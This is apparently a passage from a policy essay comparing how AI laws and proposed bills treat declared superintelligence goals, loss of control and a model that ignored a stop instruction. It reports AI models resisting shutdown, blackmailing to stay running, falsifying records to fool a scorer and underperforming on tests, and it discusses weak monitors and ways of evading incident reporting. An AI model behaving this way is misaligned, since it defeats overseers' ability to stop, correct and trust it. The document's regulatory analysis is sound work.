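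This definition doesn't cover a declared aim of superintelligence, for two reasons. First, it applies to AI systems, meaning finished products, while a general-purpose model's class depends on its capability and training compute. Second, an intended purpose is a use, such as screening applicants, whereas "We are building superintelligence" describes how capable a future system will be, not what it will be used for. Developers of general-purpose models must document the tasks they intend a model to perform, but this doesn't change the model's class.

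A developer's plans have legal effect in only one part of the Act, which requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will meet it. Stating a goal of superintelligence can't trigger this duty, but deciding to start a very large training run can, even before the model exists.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) states its goal in its name, but it sells nothing, so it could train the strongest model in the world and be exempt from those duties. It would still have to report critical safety incidents.

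SB 53 covers loss of control in two definitions. A "catastrophic risk" is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The listed causes include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A "critical safety incident" includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".

A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" can be a critical safety incident even if no one is injured. It counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger.

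The developer in the stop case would not have to report the failure under these definitions, because nobody was hurt and the model carried on openly. If the model had told the operator that it had stopped and then kept running, the developer might have had to report it. Treating hidden disobedience more seriously makes some sense, since people are less likely to catch it. But the state may not learn of an open failure to stop until a similar one injures somebody. Large developers do have to send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and a careful developer would mention the failure there.

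The compute threshold in California's SB 53 may already be out of date. If Kaplan's training figures for Anthropic's 2026 Claude models include all the compute the law counts, most of those models are not frontier models under the law, although they are among the most capable in the world.

SB 53 attaches no consequences to declaring superintelligence as a goal, but it does restrict other public statements. Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless they made it reasonably and in good faith. If an executive announced that the company had solved the control problem, while knowing that its monitors had missed half the planted failures the month before, the company could be fined up to $1 million.

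New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with wording that suited the stop case better. A reportable incident could include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Lawmakers later amended the act to follow California's law much more closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 315 in Illinois provides for audits. An audit lets someone other than the developer check whether it followed its safety plan, but a company with a weak plan can pass easily.

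### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Signing it was not a declaration that a company is building superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that a week earlier, President Trump had told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. In official US usage, the phrase may now cover ordinary AI systems such as spam filters.

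In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to testing by the Department of Energy. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that acts against its operators' instructions or undermines a shutdown mechanism, even if it causes no harm. The ignored stop instruction fits this definition better than it fits any of the laws above. A bill summary from Senator Blackburn's office describes an evaluation programme in the same department that would also collect data on loss-of-control scenarios.

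The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also defines superintelligence and would have the department propose options to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation. But a developer's duties would depend on the size of its training runs, not on its stated goal.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence itself, and they changed their definition of it while drafting the bill. The first definition, in their one-page summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The later definition covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". It appears in the press release for the bill's introduction on 23 September, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both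 definitions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the American government.

The first version would have banned AGI by most definitions, and perhaps some models already on sale. The second is narrower but still doesn't specify which humans a system has to outperform. If it means the median person, a system slightly better than Google DeepMind's standard for AGI would be illegal. If it means the best experts in each field, the ban would start much later.

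The bill would do several other things:

- Pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.
- Make developers submit plans before they build advanced systems, and get approval before they deploy them, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports.
- Ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions.
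- Punish anyone who attempts to get round the bans, with up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and the sponsors give "subverting shutdown commands" as one of two examples. A model that ignored a stop instruction could therefore come to the department's attention even if it was far from superintelligent.

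A stated goal could also matter more in court under this proposal than under the others. In American criminal law, an attempt generally requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. Altman's description of OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" would be evidence of intention, and a large training run might be the substantial step. OpenAI could reply that it was using "superintelligence" in a different sense from the bill, and it would have a good case based on the published record.

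The bill had no number when its sponsors released it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Should the target itself trigger a rule?

The best reason to regulate the goal is that a rule triggered by a dangerous capability takes effect only after somebody has built a system that has it. *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that people can't safely rehearse the later steps of recursive self-improvement, so a regulator who waits for a test result might be too late. Sanders and Casar compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which governments try to stop before a bomb is finished.

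Sanders also argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build anything more advanced. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, supported the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, also endorsed it. Casar adds that no other industry gets to set safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

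The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one respect. Inspectors can look for highly enriched uranium, which has few innocent uses, but a company can use the same chips and training methods to build a better office assistant as to build superintelligence. Knowing the company's purpose would help regulators tell the two projects apart, but a purpose is much easier to hide than uranium.

People who face 20 years in prison also need to know what the bill prohibits, and the ban on systems able to deceive humans makes that hard to tell. OpenAI's agents falsified records in July to fool an automated scorer, and most current models could write a convincing lie if asked. Read literally, this ban might cover almost every advanced model in use. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, and called for "a more measured approach".

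A rule that applied only to companies that announced the goal would be worse still, because it would reward silence. It could also be unconstitutional in the United States if it punished the announcement itself. However, the Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that prosecutors may use what people say as evidence of what they intended. A ban on building superintelligence could therefore treat public statements as evidence, as long as the offense was building it rather than announcing the goal.

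The Sanders and Casar bill's requirement that developers submit plans before development starts is a workable idea. Regulators would not have to guess a developer's aim from interviews, and developers that never mention superintelligence in public would have to file too. The regulator could ask for the expected capability, the planned computing power and whether the model will help build its successor, all of which are easier to check than a claim to be building superintelligence.

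### What companies tell investors and customers

Older laws give some public statements legal effect. Under American securities law, investors can sue over a false or misleading statement if it was material, meaning important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. For most statements, including those in blog posts and interviews, they must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. But when a company first sells shares to the public, buyers can sue it over a material error in its registration document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

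Even so, a stated goal is hard to sue over because it is about the future. A company that honestly aimed at superintelligence and failed did not lie. Courts also tend to ignore vague optimism because they assume no sensible investor relies on it. But an opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out facts that seriously undermine it. "We expect to build superintelligence by 2028" could therefore cause legal trouble for a company whose researchers had just told its board that the project had stalled.

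The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has mostly pursued simpler exaggerations. In 2024 two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. So far, companies have faced legal pressure mainly for overstating what AI can do, so an assessor has a modest reason to trust specific claims about present capability more than forecasts.

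Consumer-protection law may apply to agents that don't stop when told to sooner than any AI statute does. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. It used this power against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the service worked as well as a human one, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. If a developer advertises that users can stop its agent at any time, but knows that the agent sometimes carries on, the claim is false and anyone can check it. A developer's stated goal of building superintelligence is probably harder to challenge under this rule, because few people choose an agent for that reason.

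These laws punish false statements, so they don't cover a failure to stop agents if the company made no promise about stopping them. Private companies also disclose much less to the public than listed ones do, and SSI has no prospectus.

A company's stated purpose can have legal force if it is written into the company's charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced A.I." for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Under Delaware law, directors of such a company must balance that purpose against shareholders' returns. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Observer reports that Anthropic's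 seven founders would together control 50.1% of ordinary shareholder votes, so unhappy investors would have trouble changing the company's direction except by suing.

OpenAI accepted a stronger rule when it restructured in October 2025. Its agreement with Delaware's attorney general requires directors of its business to consider only the company's mission, not investors' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. That mission concerns AGI, so the chief executive's more ambitious statements about superintelligence don't add to the legal duty.

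### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's registration document, filed with the SEC on 26 October 2026, is the best example so far of a frontier developer describing its aims and risks under threat of liability. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warnings that models could "resist shutdown" and might blackmail people to stay in operation. Anthropic also warns that if its models help to build later ones, they could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that progress could outrun its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models.

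An assessor shouldn't treat the length of the list of risks as a measure of danger. Companies include risks partly to protect themselves, since an investor who has read a warning will find it harder to sue if the harm occurs. A lawyer would probably advise Anthropic to mention shutdown resistance whether its likelihood was one in ten or one in ten thousand. Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks the company plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly, and tries to sound like an ordinary business.

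Anthropic's own staff have been blunter. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out in September that the company would soon have to describe the risk to the SEC, just after the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned over that risk. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI from any developer kills everyone is also much starker than the quoted warnings. The law requires a company to disclose material facts, not every employee's forecast, but an investor might reasonably want to know that someone responsible for making the models safe is so worried.

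An assessor can learn more from a change to the document than from the original list. By 5 November Anthropic had amended it to warn that "we may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #193*, 2026). Companies don't usually add the word "imminently" as boilerplate, so something had probably changed in the company's measurements or in its lawyers' view of them. Either would be a reason to expect much stronger models sooner.

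The warning still depends on Anthropic's own definition, which the company can change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, five months after version 3.0 took effect. An assessor should save the version in force on the day of the filing, because a later statement that the company has not met its threshold might refer to a different threshold.

The word "may" in the prospectus also matters. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that describing a risk as a mere possibility can mislead investors if it has already happened. Cotra, who had studied Anthropic's data for METR, thought the company seemed to have passed the threshold already. This does not show that the prospectus was misleading, since Anthropic may in good faith read its own definition differently, and the timing also matters. But a prospectus can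 turn an argument about a safety policy into a legal question.

The same reasoning applies to the ignored stop instruction. If a company's prospectus warned that its models "could" resist shutdown when one of them already had, an investor could argue that the wording was misleading. That argument would probably fail if the model had only kept running for one harmless minute on a test machine, because a reasonable investor would not have cared. It would be much stronger if the company had seen the same fault in three successive models and was about to base its products on the next one.

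Regulators can also use the prospectus as a record of Anthropic's goal. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The plan is in tension with Amodei's request for limits on AI that builds AI, though the two are compatible if people keep supervising each step or if the limits apply to everyone. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic does not plan to slow down alone.

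The spending figures also support the goal. The 10 November version of the prospectus lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Altman's figure of $1.4 trillion for OpenAI is larger, but he gave it in a public post. The smaller figure in the prospectus is better evidence of what a developer will be able to build.

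| Law or bill | What triggers it | Does it cover loss of control? | Effect of a declared aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Capability, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Yes, by name in the Code | None for models; an advertised use can change how regulators class a product |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ calculations, with heavier duties for large companies | Yes, but mostly when it causes injury | None; misleading claims about catastrophic risk are illegal |
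| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ calculations | Yes, with no requirement of harm | None |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Building superintelligence, or attempting to | Yes, as disempowerment of humanity and subverting shutdown | Possible evidence of intent |
| Securities law | A statement that matters to investors | Only as a risk to disclose | Liability if it is false or misleading |
| Consumer-protection law | A claim that matters to customers | Only if the company advertises control | Little, unless it misleads customers |

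### Choosing the trigger

A regulator can make a new rule depend on what a system can do, what the system or its developer has done, or what the developer says it wants to build. A company could avoid each kind of rule, so the choice depends partly on which kind of avoidance would be hardest to get away with.

A rule triggered by a model's capability applies whether or not the developer has stated its goal, and it can apply before anything goes wrong. Legislators usually measure capability by training compute, because a company knows that number in advance. But a company can stay below the threshold by training more efficiently, as Anthropic may have done without trying to avoid the rule. If regulators use test scores instead, a developer could choose easy tests, and a model that recognises a test might perform badly on purpose. Regulators can make the trigger harder to avoid by combining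 compute with several tests and lowering the compute threshold as training methods improve.

A conduct trigger, such as a duty to report any failed shutdown, depends on an event, so it requires no forecast. But a company can avoid reporting by keeping few logs, using a weak monitor, or describing what happened as part of an experiment. California's exception for tests designed to provoke deception is reasonable, because otherwise good safety researchers would have to file a stream of incident reports, but it gives developers a reason to describe more of their work as such tests. Planted failures would help, since a regulator could ask how many of them the developer's monitors had caught. A duty that begins only after an injury loses most of the warning that a conduct trigger could provide.

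A rule that depends on a company's stated goal is the easiest kind to avoid. The company can stop using the word "superintelligence", use it very broadly, as the American government now does, or leave statements of the goal to its chief executive's personal blog. Regulators can't fix this by defining superintelligence better, because the company chooses how to describe its goal.

Capability is the best trigger for deciding which developers a law covers, because it applies before any accident and doesn't depend on publicity, while conduct is best for deciding when a regulator must step in. Regulators should consider a developer's aim only as stated in the plans it has to file, where a false answer would be an offence. Embedded evaluators or auditors could compare those plans with the company's computing records. A developer could still write a vague plan or change its mind, so the law would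 have to require it to update the plan before departing from it.

In the stop case, the developer would already have been covered because of its model's capability when the model ignored the instruction. The developer would have to report the failure within days, even though nobody was hurt. The regulator would then see from the filed plan that a successor was due to start training the following month and would work on AI research. That would be a good reason to ask for proof of a fix before the training began, even if the company had never used the word "superintelligence".
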